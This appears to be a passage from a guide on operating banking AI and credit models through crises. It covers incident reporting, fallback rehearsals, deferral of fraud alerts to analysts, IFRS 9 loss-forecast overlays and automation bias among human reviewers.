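A bank must file its first report of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Someone other than the duty manager should write the report, because she will be busy. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* notes that DORA also prescribes terms for contracts with technology suppliers. A bank can therefore use the contract to secure access to a supplier's kill switch.

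DORA is mainly about technology that breaks or comes under attack. If a credit model has no technical fault but handles payment holidays wrongly, that may not count as an incident. A bank could therefore meet DORA's requirements and still have no plan for taking decisions away from a model that is working as designed.

### A useful rehearsal

In many rehearsals, managers sit around a table and describe what they would do. These discussions can reveal confusion about who is in charge, but not whether passwords still work or whether the fallback can handle a full day's payments.

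A rehearsal is better when staff aren't warned about it. A few people plan it, including an executive who can cancel it if a real problem arises. They replay a copy of all the payments from a busy day, such as payday, on equipment that can't move real money. They might also declare the duty manager unreachable and switch off the internal telephone directory. Buch suggests scenarios such as very fast attacks, ransomware and the loss of a cloud supplier. A bank should add one in which all the equipment works but the model is wrong, since ordinary technology exercises leave that out.

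Observers note the time of each step. In the example of the filter that holds every payment, about 70 payments arrive each minute, and the results might look like this:

| Event | Time | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| The filter starts holding every payment | 10:00 | |
| Staff recognize the fault | 10:12 | 12 minutes to detect |
| The duty manager declares a hand-off | 10:47 | 35 minutes to decide |
| The fallback reaches full speed | 11:50 | 63 minutes to restore service |
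| The last delayed payment goes out | 16:07 | 4 hours 17 minutes to clear the queue |

By 11:50, there are 7,700 payments waiting. The fallback can process 100 a minute, but 70 new ones arrive each minute, so the queue shrinks by only 30 a minute. A bank that measured the outage only until service resumed would report less than two hours, although some customers waited much longer.

If the duty manager had decided in 15 minutes, the fallback would have started 20 minutes earlier with 1,400 fewer payments in the queue, and the last payment would have gone out at 15:00. Giving her clearer authority could therefore save more than an hour without any new technology.

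Large rehearsals take skilled people away from other work. AFME, which represents banks in European financial markets, asked the European Central Bank to delay inspections and simulated attacks because both draw on the same specialists. The central bank postponed an annual technology questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. Banks can supplement a big exercise with small ones, for example by sending 1% of real payments through the fallback every week. This would reveal an expired password or a missing permission before a crisis and give staff some practice.

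### Conditions for return

Managers will want the software back as soon as the queue grows, but a longer queue is a poor reason to trust it. Before any trial, staff should know what caused the failure and have either fixed the cause or adapted the model to the new conditions. The incoming data must be complete again, and someone should have tested the kill switch.

The system then receives the same cases as the staff and records what it would have done, but its decisions have no effect. Staff don't see those decisions, because they might copy them and make the system look better than it is.

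Suppose the filter and the staff disagree on 300 of 10,000 payments. A senior analyst examines all 300 without knowing who made which decision, and finds that the filter was right on 220 and the staff on 80. That is encouraging, but she should also check a sample of the payments on which they agreed, in case both missed the same frauds. If she checks 300 of the filter's decisions at random and finds no mistakes, the bank can be 95% confident that the filter's error rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 decisions with no mistakes. These results apply only to the conditions during the trial, so a trial in a quiet week gives little assurance about how the filter will perform on payday.

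Loans need more caution because defaults appear months later. A trial can show that the credit model and the loan officers choose different applicants, but not yet which choices were better. The lender could restart the model with small loans to people whose records the crisis hasn't distorted, and leave other applications to loan officers until it has more evidence.

After the trial, the bank restores the system in stages. The fraud filter might handle 5% of payments for a day, then 25% for a period that includes a payday, and then all of them. The bank should choose these payments at random, because a filter that gets only the easy ones will appear to have recovered when it hasn't. The bank should also write down in advance which results would move the filter back a stage. If staff took over when the filter flagged 3% of genuine payments, they might hand control back only after several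 days below 1%. If the same threshold were used for taking over and handing back, control could pass back and forth every few hours.

The fallback stays ready until the system has worked at full volume, and sometimes the bank should keep the simpler method for longer. In one of the Financial Stability Board's cases, a large international bank tested a new machine-learning model in its trading business against its existing non-AI method. The new model did not consistently perform better, and its training data did not represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old method.

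## Sharing cases between the system and too few staff

A crisis can multiply the cases that need a person while the number of staff stays the same. In the earlier example, a fraud filter raises about 3,090 alerts a day after customers change their habits, but the bank's 14 analysts can check only about 600, leaving 2,490 unchecked. If the bank kept them all for later review, 12,450 would be waiting after five days, enough to occupy the whole team for almost 21 days even if no new alerts arrived. The bank therefore has to decide which 600 to check each day and what to do with the rest.

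### The options and their costs

As before, suppose blocking an honest payment costs £50 and missing a fraud costs £2,000 on average. Most of the stolen money is in a few large payments.

| Size of flagged payment | Honest payments | Frauds | Average loss per fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under £200 | 1,470 | 30 | £100 |
| £200 to £2,000 | 1,150 | 40 | £675 |
| Over £2,000 | 380 | 20 | £7,500 |

Two of the options below need further assumptions. For raising the alert threshold, we assume that the 600 highest-scoring alerts contain 50 of the 90 frauds. For the temporary rule, we assume that releasing orders from well-known supermarkets clears 2,000 alerts but lets through ten frauds of £200 each.

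| Option | Fraud losses | Honest payments left blocked | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 600 at random and leave the rest blocked | £0 | 2,420 | £121,000 |
| Check 600 at random and release the rest | £145,000 | 0 | £145,000 |
| Raise the threshold until only 600 alerts remain | £80,000 | 0 | £80,000 |
| Release payments under £200, check 600 others at random and leave the rest blocked | £3,000 | 950 | £51,000 |
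| Hold and check all payments over £2,000, then 200 medium ones, and release the rest | £25,000 | 0 | £25,000 |
| Add the temporary rule, check 600 of the remaining alerts at random and leave the rest blocked | £2,000 | 450 | £25,000 |

These figures assume that staff make no mistakes and that checking causes no costly delay. They also leave out the ten frauds a day that the filter never flags.

Raising the threshold is the quickest option because it changes only one setting, but it relies on scores that the crisis may have distorted. Checking large payments first costs much less and doesn't use the scores to choose among the alerts. The temporary rule does about as well, and the bank could combine it with checking large payments first. The rule needs an expiry date and a daily check because thieves will look for payments that it lets through.

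Each person borrowed from another department helps only a little. If the analysts check large payments first, the bank releases 990 medium payments unchecked, each with an expected loss of about £23. A borrowed colleague who needs 20 minutes per alert could check 21 a day and prevent about £480 in expected losses. Checking all 990 in a day would take about 47 such colleagues, and the experienced analysts would have to stop checking payments to train them.

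### Ranking by expected loss

A payment's expected loss is the chance of fraud multiplied by the amount the bank would lose. A 2% chance of losing £20,000 is an expected loss of £400, so it ranks above a 30% chance of losing £200, an expected loss of £60. Ranking by the chance of fraud alone would put them in the wrong order.

This ranking assumes that the bank releases whatever staff don't check. If it can block a payment instead, it also has to consider the harm to an honest customer. Let p be the chance of fraud, L the loss from a fraud and H the harm from blocking an honest payment. Without a check, the bank's cheaper option costs

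min(p × L, (1 − p) × H)

This is also the most that a check can save. The table applies it to four payments, two of which have urgent deadlines.

| Payment | Chance of fraud | Harm if blocked | Expected cost of releasing | Expected cost of blocking | Most a check can save |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 deposit on a house, due today | 2% | £3,000 | £400 | £2,940 | £400 |
| £900 rent, due today | 10% | £300 | £90 | £270 | £90 |
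| £20,000 transfer between savings accounts | 2% | £50 | £400 | £49 | £49 |
| £200 online order | 30% | £50 | £60 | £35 | £35 |

The two £20,000 payments have the same expected loss, but only the savings transfer can wait. Staff should therefore check the house deposit first and the rent next, while the software blocks the other two payments until someone is free.

The order also depends on how long each check takes. If checking the deposit takes an hour, an analyst could check six rent payments in that time and save up to £540 instead of £400. The harm from a delay also changes during the day. Holding a wage payment from nine until eleven may do no damage, but holding it past the last payment run could leave someone without money for the weekend. The bank should update the ranking as deadlines approach.

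### When holds expire

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated a similar problem on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. A Brazilian bank can hold a suspicious payment for up to 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night. In the simulation, the payment goes through if no analyst has decided by then. The money is hard to recover afterwards. In 2025, the official recovery procedure returned only 9% of the value in accepted fraud claims.

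The table compares two rules. The fixed rule blocks payments with the highest scores and sends those with the next highest to analysts. The queue-aware rule blocks nothing automatically and raises its alert threshold as the queue grows.

| Result | Fixed rule, six analysts | Queue-aware rule, six analysts | Fixed rule, three analysts | Queue-aware rule, three analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that expired unchecked | 2% | 1% | 77% | 12% |
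| Fraud value stopped before payment | 57% | 52% | 24% | 40% |
| Fraud value finally lost | 12% | 22% | 32% | 31% |

With three analysts, the queue-aware rule stopped far more fraud before payment than the fixed rule did, but final losses were about equal because the simulation applies the same rule at every bank, so the fixed rule can still catch stolen money as thieves move it between accounts. A single bank can't count on other banks using the same rule, so it should give more weight to the fraud stopped before payment.

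When analysts' hours were spread evenly across the day, 52% of the fixed rule's alerts expired. Matching the shifts to the times when alerts arrived cut this to 2% without adding hours. With five times the normal amount of fraud and the same six analysts, all the rules performed poorly, stopping only 9% to 16% of the fraud by value before payment.

Both rules also failed when the fraud scores became unreliable. The queue-aware rule could raise its threshold only to 0.999, and so many payments scored above this that 99% of alerts expired. Zeimarani and colleagues tried a version that sends analysts a set share of payments, chosen by highest score. This version did better with moderately bad scores but worse with good ones. With the least reliable scores, the fixed rule blocked about 423,000 honest payments in 20 days, and the total cost was almost eight times the value of the fraud. Automatic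 blocks therefore need an hourly limit, like the AI agent's account freezes in the earlier example.

The simulation uses assumed figures for the analysts' speed and accuracy and for the harm of a wrongly blocked payment, so it is better evidence of how these rules can fail than of how much money a particular bank would lose.

### Sending cases to whoever is more likely to be right

The simplest way to defer is to send staff the cases the model is least certain about, but staff may be no better than the model at judging those cases.

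Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right about payment A and a 90% chance of being right about payment B. An analyst has a 65% chance for A and a 97% chance for B. Although the model is less likely to be right about A, giving A to the analyst lowers the chance of a correct decision by five percentage points, while giving her B raises it by seven.

Learning to defer, a method that researchers have developed since 2018, takes this into account. Using past cases, software estimates how likely the model and the person are to be right about a case with data x. The system passes the case to the person when

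P(person is right | x) > P(model is right | x)

This rule still doesn't limit anyone's workload. If one analyst were better than the model and all her colleagues on every case, she would receive every case. A system with work limits instead assigns cases in batches, such as an hour's alerts, and aims for the most correct decisions without exceeding anyone's limit.

Assigning each case as it arrives to whoever is best at it can waste scarce skill. Suppose Anna and Ben can each take one more case. Anna has a 95% chance of being right about an easy case and 90% about a hard one, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. If the easy case arrives first and goes to Anna, Ben gets the hard one, and together they make 1.55 correct decisions on average. If Ben takes the easy case and Anna the hard one, the average rises to 1.80.

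### FiFAR and DeCCaF

Researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai developed early tests of deferral with work limits. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of one million artificial bank-account applications, modelled on real ones, with the decisions of 50 simulated analysts. Each analyst's chance of error depends on the details of the application. Some analysts rely heavily on the fraud model's score, and others are more likely to wrongly refuse older customers.

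Alves and colleagues compared three methods in 300 scenarios. The simplest refused the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, sent the next highest to randomly chosen analysts until the analysts had no capacity left, and accepted the rest. The other two predicted which mistakes each analyst would make. One assigned applications one at a time, and the other looked for the best assignment across a whole batch.

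The loss counts each missed fraud as 1 and each wrongful refusal as about 0.05. The fraud model alone had a loss of 918. With a mixed team of analysts, the loss was about 755 for the simple method and about 780 for the two learned methods. The training data may have contained too few frauds to predict the analysts' mistakes reliably. The batch method beat the simple one when all the analysts had more predictable habits, such as following the model's score.

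*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) introduced DeCCaF. It combines a fraud model, a second model that estimates each analyst's chance of being right, and a program that assigns each batch of cases within the analysts' workload limits. Training gives more weight to costly mistakes. DeCCaF needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which makes it more practical for banks than methods that require the whole team to judge every case.

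They tested it on alerts from the same kind of data, with nine simulated analysts and six scenarios that varied alert volume and error costs. The table shows the cost of errors per 100 alerts in two of those scenarios, counting a missed fraud as 1.

| Method | If a wrongful refusal costs 0.057 | If a wrongful refusal costs 0.011 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every application that raises an alert | 4.79 | 0.96 |
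| Let the model decide every alert | 4.58 | 0.96 |
| Assign alerts at random | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| Earlier learned method | 3.63 | 0.84 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 | 0.79 |

Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, but did no better than random assignment in the scenario in the last column. The tests also didn't reproduce a severe staff shortage. Each of the nine analysts received about a tenth of the alerts, as did the model, so people decided about nine tenths, whereas the bank with 3,090 alerts can check only a fifth.

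The DeCCaF paper also warns against a common design in which the model learns to specialize in the cases it will keep. This leaves it weakest on the cases it passes to staff, which it would have to decide itself if staff were suddenly unavailable.

### Learning while the queue grows

Newer methods try to learn during operation. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes earlier methods that limit workloads as "largely offline", meaning they learn from a fixed set of old data. Its own method learns while the system runs who is accurate at which tasks, and keeps each person's workload within their long-run capacity.

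Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, also take the length of the queue into account. Their system passes a case to a person when

c × (1 − h) > M(b)

where c is the cost of a wrong decision and h is the system's accuracy on cases about which it is equally confident. M(b) is the cost of adding a case to a queue of b cases, including the delay to later ones. If a wrong decision costs £500 and the system is right 95% of the time, deciding the case automatically costs £25 on average. If adding a case costs £8 when the queue is empty and £30 when 50 cases are waiting, the system should pass the case on in the first situation and decide it alone in the second.

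The system can estimate its accuracy, h, only from cases that people have checked. If it gets a few early cases right by chance, it may stop passing similar ones to people and never correct its overestimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate until there is enough evidence. In a run of 50,000 cases, their formula treats 20 correct answers out of 20 as an accuracy of 52%, and 200 out of 200 as 94%.

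This caution would suit a bank whose model has just become unreliable, but it sends more cases to staff who may already have too many. Saketos and colleagues tested the method on mathematical and medical questions, and assumed that the human experts are always right and conditions stay stable.

### Why a crisis can mislead the deferral rule

Montreuil, in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, presents learned deferral as a remedy for AI failures on inputs unlike the training data, including in finance. Deferral can help if the system recognizes that a case is unfamiliar. But the deferral rule also learns from past data, so it can be wrong for the same reason as the model.

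Suppose a rule divides cases between a fraud filter and analysts using data from 2019, when the filter was right on about 95% of first online orders and analysts on about 85%. The rule therefore assigns these orders to the filter. When shops close and everyone starts ordering online, the filter's accuracy falls to 60%, but the rule still uses the old 95%. As a result, it keeps assigning the filter the cases where analysts could help most.

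*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) allows for changes in the person's accuracy, for example as a radiologist tires during a long shift. But it assumes the task itself stays the same, which isn't true in a crisis.

Retraining the rule may take too long. DeCCaF learned from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst, and it performed worse with less data. An analyst who checks 42 alerts a day would need 69 working days, or more than three months, to make that many decisions under the new conditions.

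Another weakness in the evidence is that the analysts are simulated. FiFAR and DeCCaF generate each analyst's decision by taking the correct answer and changing it with some probability. Simulated analysts can't phone a customer to learn something new, or misunderstand a relief scheme announced that morning. Alves and colleagues caution that a bank would need decisions from real people to train a system for actual use.

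### What to do on the first day

On the first day, a bank can sort most payments using facts that the crisis hasn't distorted, such as the amount and the time by which the money must arrive. The 14 analysts could divide their 600 checks like this:

1. **Large payments (400 checks).** The bank holds every flagged payment over £2,000 until someone has checked it, starting with the most urgent.
2. **Medium payments (140 checks).** Analysts check the ones where a mistake would do the most harm, such as rent due that day. The software releases the others before their deadlines.
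3. **A random sample (60 checks).** Analysts check alerts of all sizes, regardless of their scores.

The software releases flagged payments under £200 but sets a daily limit per customer so that a thief can't empty an account in small steps. Managers also move shifts to the hours when most alerts arrive.

The checks used on the random sample might otherwise have stopped up to £1,400 of fraud a day, but the sample shows what has changed. On an ordinary day, 15% of alerts are frauds. If only two of the 60 sampled alerts are frauds, the share has almost certainly fallen, because a result that low would occur less than once in 200 samples if the share were still 15%.

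After five days, the bank has 300 randomly chosen alerts to test a temporary rule on. About 194 of them should be supermarket orders that the rule would release, and perhaps one of those would be fraud. If analysts find ten frauds, the rule would let through about ten times as much fraud as the bank expected, and it should not go live. The same sample can help retrain the filter, because the old scores did not affect which of these alerts staff checked.

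## Correcting a model's output by expert adjustment

When a bank has too many cases to examine one by one, its staff can correct the model's output for a whole group at once with an expert adjustment, or overlay. Banks used overlays most visibly in 2020, when forecasting loan losses. They kept their models running and changed the results for borrowers whose prospects they thought the models had predicted wrongly. The forecasts affected banks' profits and capital, and therefore how much the banks could lend, but they didn't decide individual applications.

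### How a bank forecasts loan losses

Under IFRS 9, the accounting standard for loans in Britain, the European Union and many other countries, a bank can't wait for borrowers to default before it recognizes a loss. It has to make a provision, an amount it deducts from profit now to cover losses it expects later. For a group of similar loans, the calculation is

expected credit loss = probability of default × share lost after a default × amount owed

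Suppose a bank has lent £1 billion. Its model estimates that 2% of the loans will default and that the bank will lose 40% of what those borrowers owe, so the expected loss is £8 million. Then a lockdown begins. Hotels and restaurants owe £200 million of the total, and staff judge that 10% of those loans will default.

| Borrowers | Amount owed | Model's default probability | Model's expected loss | Adjusted default probability | Adjusted expected loss |
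|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels and restaurants | £200 million | 2% | £1.6 million | 10% | £8.0 million |
| All others | £800 million | 2% | £6.4 million | 2% | £6.4 million |
| Total | £1 billion | | £8.0 million | | £14.4 million |

The adjustment adds £6.4 million to the provision and leaves the model's result for the other borrowers alone.

Some human judgement enters the forecast even without an overlay. In the process described in PwC's *Key considerations in applying post-model adjustments or 'overlays'*, staff form a view of the future, apply it to models based on past relationships, and feed in data. They then use overlays to make up for shortcomings in the models or the data.

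The bank must also decide how far ahead to look. For most loans, it provides only for losses from defaults it expects in the next 12 months. If a borrower's credit risk has risen significantly since the loan began, the bank moves the loan to what the standard calls stage 2 and provides for expected losses over the loan's remaining life. If staff expect 20% of the hotels and restaurants to default before their loans end, moving all their loans to stage 2 doubles the provision from £8 million to £16 million.

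### Why the models misread 2020

British economic output fell by about a fifth in the second quarter of 2020, the largest quarterly fall on record. Many loss models estimate defaults from forecasts of output and unemployment, based on earlier recessions. Suppose a model adds 0.3 percentage points to the default probability for each 1% fall in annual output. A 10% fall then raises the probability from 2% to 5%, and the expected loss on £1 billion of loans from £8 million to £20 million.

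During the pandemic in 2020, governments paid wages and guaranteed loans, and lenders granted payment holidays. About a quarter fewer companies became insolvent in England and Wales that year than in 2019, so a model based only on the fall in economic output would have predicted far too many defaults. One that relied on missed payments could have predicted too few, because payment holidays hid financial trouble. Staff might therefore have had to lower the default estimate for borrowers in general and raise it for hotels.

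In March 2020, the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes IFRS 9, said it expected banks to consider overlays when their models could not reflect the pandemic and government support, according to EY's *IASB and regulators highlight IFRS 9 ECL requirements during the coronavirus pandemic* (2020).

### The size of the adjustments

The IASB's *Literature review update* (2024), a staff paper, describes a study of 122 European banks in which the share using overlays, or expert adjustments to a model's output, rose from 25% in 2019 to 91% in 2020. Among banks that disclosed amounts, overlays averaged 15% of all provisions for loan losses. In Britain, adjustments were still raising modelled losses by about 21% in June 2021 (Bank of England, 2021), so they made up about 17% of the total.

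Expert adjustments, or overlays, also outlasted the lockdowns. The European Central Bank asked 51 banks about their provisions in late 2022 and again a year later. The ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) found that overlays still made up about a quarter of provisions on performing loans (those not in default), with no visible downward trend. By then, banks were using them to account for risks from energy supply, inflation, war and climate change.

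The audit firm Forvis Mazars found smaller and falling shares at 26 large European banks. Overlays made up 16% of all loan provisions in 2021, 12% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, according to its *Financial reporting of European banks* (2025). The 2026 edition puts the share at 9% for 2025.

These figures differ partly because Forvis Mazars also counts provisions for defaulted loans. Suppose a bank has provisions of £100 million, of which £40 million covers performing loans. An overlay of £10 million is then 25% of the provisions on performing loans but 10% of the total.

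A falling share doesn't show how much money banks released back into profit, because an overlay also shrinks when a bank builds the same risk into its model, or when the loans default and the bank uses the provision to cover the loss. Some euro-area banks have released relatively little. *Novel Challenges from Novel Risks* (2026), by the consultancy d-fine, reports that these banks still hold general adjustments worth 50% to 60% of their pandemic peak.

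### Whether the adjusted forecasts were closer

No published study appears to have tested whether banks' adjusted forecasts came closer to actual losses than the unadjusted ones. Many banks may not know either. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2023), which monitors how banks apply IFRS 9, concluded that they needed to invest more in backtesting their loss forecasts.

The indirect evidence is mixed. According to the IASB's staff paper, provisions rose during the pandemic although default rates did not rise significantly, which suggests that banks expected more losses than they suffered in those years. The study of 122 banks suggests the opposite, because provisions fell short of its benchmark, the results of the EBA's stress tests, even at banks with large overlays. But a stress test assumes a severe recession, so a shortfall doesn't prove that a bank's forecast was too low.

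Provisions were also a poor guide to which loans would go bad. Behn and Couaillier (2023) studied individual euro area loans in *Determinants of credit risk provisioning in uncertain times* and found that banks still made most of their provisions when a borrower defaulted. Raising the loss estimate for all hotels can make the total more accurate without helping to identify the hotels that will fail.

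Even good data on losses would need careful interpretation, because staff were forecasting an average over several possible futures. Their 10% forecast for hotels and restaurants, for example, could have been an average of two scenarios.

| Scenario | Chance | Borrowers who default | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government support continues | 60% | 3% | £2.4 million |
| Government support ends early | 40% | 20.5% | £16.4 million |
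| Average | | 10% | £8.0 million |

If support continues, the actual loss of £2.4 million is much closer to the model's £1.6 million than to the staff's £8 million, even though the staff judged the risk correctly. Over many such adjustments, the model's forecasts would be £6.4 million too low on average, while the staff's would be about right. The bank should therefore record both scenarios. If support continues, it can then compare the actual default rate with 3%, which is a fairer test of the staff's judgement than comparing it with 10%.

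A 2018 laboratory experiment, summarized by EFRAG (2023), which advises the European Union on accounting standards, offers some support for letting managers use forward-looking information. Managers who could use it set aside larger and more adequate reserves. Because the experiment predates the pandemic, it provides little evidence of how managers would act in their first lockdown.

### Smoothed profits

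An overlay can also make a bank's profits look steadier than they are. Suppose a bank earns £50 million in a good year and adds a £10 million overlay for "general uncertainty", which leaves a profit of £40 million. The next year it earns £30 million, decides the uncertainty has passed and releases the overlay. It reports £40 million again, and investors don't see that its earnings have fallen by 40%.

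The ECB found signs of this in data from the end of 2023. Banks with higher profits before provisions had made larger provisions through overlays, relative to their loans. Provisions from models showed no such link. Lending to riskier customers at higher interest rates could also explain the link, but it would normally raise the models' estimates too. The pattern is a good reason for suspicion, although the data cover only 51 banks at one date and can't show why any of them made an adjustment.

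Others disagree with the ECB. An article from GARP, an association of risk managers, calls the concern about earnings manipulation a fallacy. EFRAG's summary lists research that found no evidence that banks abused their discretion under IFRS 9. That research covers provisions in general, however, whereas the ECB separated overlays from the models' results.

Weak banks have a reason to set aside too little, because each extra provision reduces their capital. A related study by Behn and Couaillier, which the IASB's staff paper summarizes, used 30 million quarterly loan records. It found that banks with little capital to spare made smaller provisions than other banks for similar loans to the same borrower in the same period. The borrower's risk was the same, so the difference probably reflects the bank's own financial position. An overlay gives managers at such a bank another way to keep provisions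 low, simply by leaving out a group of borrowers.

### Thin reasoning and old adjustments

About a third of the banks in the ECB's review lacked a sound process for handling information and relied too much on subjective judgement. Some used "umbrella" overlays, which cover many risks with a single sum. Up to a fifth relied on older models that capture a new risk only through its effect on total economic output. The ECB points out that a trade war could bankrupt exporters without reducing total output, so these models would miss the bankruptcies.

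Adding a lump sum to the total also leaves every loan in the stage where the model put it. In the earlier example, the bank would add £6.4 million for hotels and restaurants but still treat their risk as unchanged, so it would never set aside the £16 million. The ECB calls this a contradiction. In the second round of its review, only 49% of banks let their adjustments affect staging at least partly, up from 43% a year before. The other banks had lower provisions on average.

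Differences in judgement make banks hard to compare. Damyanova and Lozano (2025), writing for S&P Global, report that overlays distorted measures of loan quality during the pandemic and were doing so again after the United States announced new tariffs in April 2025.

Old adjustments can remain in place because managers are reluctant to remove them. In an experiment described in the IASB's staff paper, 72 bank managers decided whether to reverse a credit loss after the risk had fallen. They were less likely to reverse it when defaults in general were high. This caution is understandable in a crisis, but it can leave a bank with provisions for a risk that has passed. Managers may also want a reserve they can release in a bad year.

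### A sound adjustment

Most of these problems are easier to catch if staff write down what they are changing and why. For the hotels and restaurants, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason | The lockdown has closed these businesses, and the model uses last year's accounts |
| Borrowers | A list of the loans, worth £200 million |
| Change | Replace the default probability of 2% with 10% |
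| Range | 6% to 15%, which adds between £3.2 million and £10.4 million |
| Independent challenge | A named reviewer outside the lending department |
| Expiry date | 30 June, or the end of the lockdown if that comes first |
| Later comparison | Defaults among these borrowers each quarter, against both 2% and 10% |

The 10% figure needs a source. Staff could take the accounts of 400 hotels and restaurants, remove three months' sales and count how many run out of cash. If 40 do, 10% is a reasonable starting point. Repeating the exercise with one month and six months of lost sales gives a range. The ECB recommends simulations of this kind. Managers can also use the range to see how much the judgement matters, since a difference of £7.2 million may be trivial for a large bank but alarming for a small one.

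The entry uses the word "replace" because the model's estimate may later rise to reflect the same risk. Suppose its estimate for these borrowers rises to 6% in the next quarter, for an expected loss of £4.8 million. If the bank still adds a fixed £6.4 million, the total is £11.2 million, as if 14% of the borrowers would default. Replacing the probability with 10% keeps the figure at £8 million and avoids counting the same risk twice.

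The reviewer should make an estimate before seeing the 10%, so that the figure doesn't influence it. The reviewer's pay shouldn't depend on the year's profit. It also helps to ask which borrowers are missing from the list, such as the laundries and food suppliers that depend on hotels. In *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 expected credit losses (ECL)*, a letter from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority to banks' finance chiefs, David Bailey (2025) likewise asks them to check that their adjustments are complete, because today's combination of risks probably differs from the one their models were built to capture.

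The same letter describes a useful trigger for an adjustment. Some banks had set operating boundaries, the range of economic conditions in which they expected a model to work. If a lender built its model on years when inflation stayed between 0% and 4%, a forecast of 9% gives the responsible committee a reason to question the model before any borrower defaults. Other banks had no such boundaries and no plans to introduce them.

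When an adjustment reaches its expiry date, staff should have to renew it with new evidence or explain its removal. If they do neither, a more senior committee should decide. The money set aside shouldn't flow back into profit automatically, because managers could then improve results by not deciding.

The bank has to keep the model's original figure so that it can later compare both that figure and the adjusted one with the actual outcome. The Prudential Regulation Authority wants banks to monitor results before and after adjustment, separately for different groups of borrowers. Without both figures, a bank can find out that its forecast was wrong but not whether the error came from the model or the staff's adjustment.

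### Adjusting the model or stopping it

Adjusting a model's output is better than stopping the model when staff can identify the affected group, know something about it that the model doesn't account for, and still trust the model for everyone else. Loss forecasts often meet these conditions. Banks usually have weeks to prepare them and can revise them the next quarter. If the bank stopped the model, staff would have to estimate losses on the other £800 million by hand, although nothing was wrong with that part of the forecast.

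Adjusting a model's output with an overlay can also be better than changing the model. The ECB considers an overlay the best solution when a risk is too new for reliable data, because forcing such a risk into a statistical model makes the model worse. Ignoring the risk is the worst choice. Once enough borrowers have repaid or defaulted, the bank can build the risk into the model and remove the overlay.

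Like the gradual restrictions described earlier, adjustment is a poor substitute for stopping the system completely when staff don't know what is wrong or losses mount within minutes. If a fault has scrambled the incoming data, for example, the model's output is meaningless and staff can only guess how to correct it.

A correction that works for a forecast can do harm if a bank also uses it to approve loans. In a forecast, the 10% will be too high for some hotels and too low for others, but these errors largely cancel out in the total. The lender in the earlier examples, however, refuses anyone with a default probability above 5%. If it applied the 10% to every hotel and restaurant, it would refuse them all, including the 90% that would have repaid. For loan approvals, the bank could use the adjustment to select applications for closer review, and have loan officers phone the owners before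 deciding.

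## Making human review work under pressure

A person who reviews an automated decision protects customers only if she notices when the software is wrong and can act on it. Reviewers often fail at this even in calm conditions. Some accept whatever the software recommends, some are out of practice or tired, and some see the mistake but have no authority to stop the system or no reward for doing so.

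### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the best-documented cause. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students watch instruments in a simple flight simulator, some of them with an automated aid. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two thirds of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it.

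Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong automated suggestions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists classified 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

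Warning people about automation bias also has limits. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the Act's provision on this bias requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. In a later flight-simulator experiment by Skitka's group, training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions from the automated aid, but no more likely to notice events it had missed.

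Other reviewers ignore the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits. A reviewer can also end up redoing all the software's work, a danger that *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) contrasts with automation bias. Both are serious problems for a bank when alerts increase fivefold.

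Rare errors are easy to miss, even for people looking for them. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Someone reviewing a system that is right 99% of the time is looking for errors that are just as rare.

Fatigue probably affects bank staff as well. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the Cost of Decision Fatigue*, examined 26,501 credit decisions at a large bank and found that officers approved fewer applications around midday than early or late in the day. They estimate that the bank would have collected about $509,000 more in a month if its officers had always decided as they did in the early morning. Fatigue is a likely explanation, but the applications may also have differed by time of day.

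### The hardest cases and the least practice

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, using examples from industrial plants and aircraft, that good automation can make the operator's job harder. Engineers automate the tasks they can specify, which leaves operators with the hardest cases and takes away the easy ones that would have kept them in practice. When operators have to take over, something is usually wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than normal, but they are likely to have less skill and more work.

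Bainbridge thought the operators of her time were relying on skills they had learned before automation, which their successors would never acquire. A bank has the same problem if its best underwriters are the ones who approved loans by hand 15 years ago. People remember what they use often, and classroom teaching doesn't last without practice.

A person who takes over also needs to know what has been happening. Plant operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. If a reviewer took half an hour to do this in the earlier example of a filter that holds every payment, another 2,100 payments would be held in the meantime. Watching the system all day wouldn't solve this, because people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a screen where little happens. Keeping a log doesn't help much either, since people can write down numbers without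 noticing what they are.

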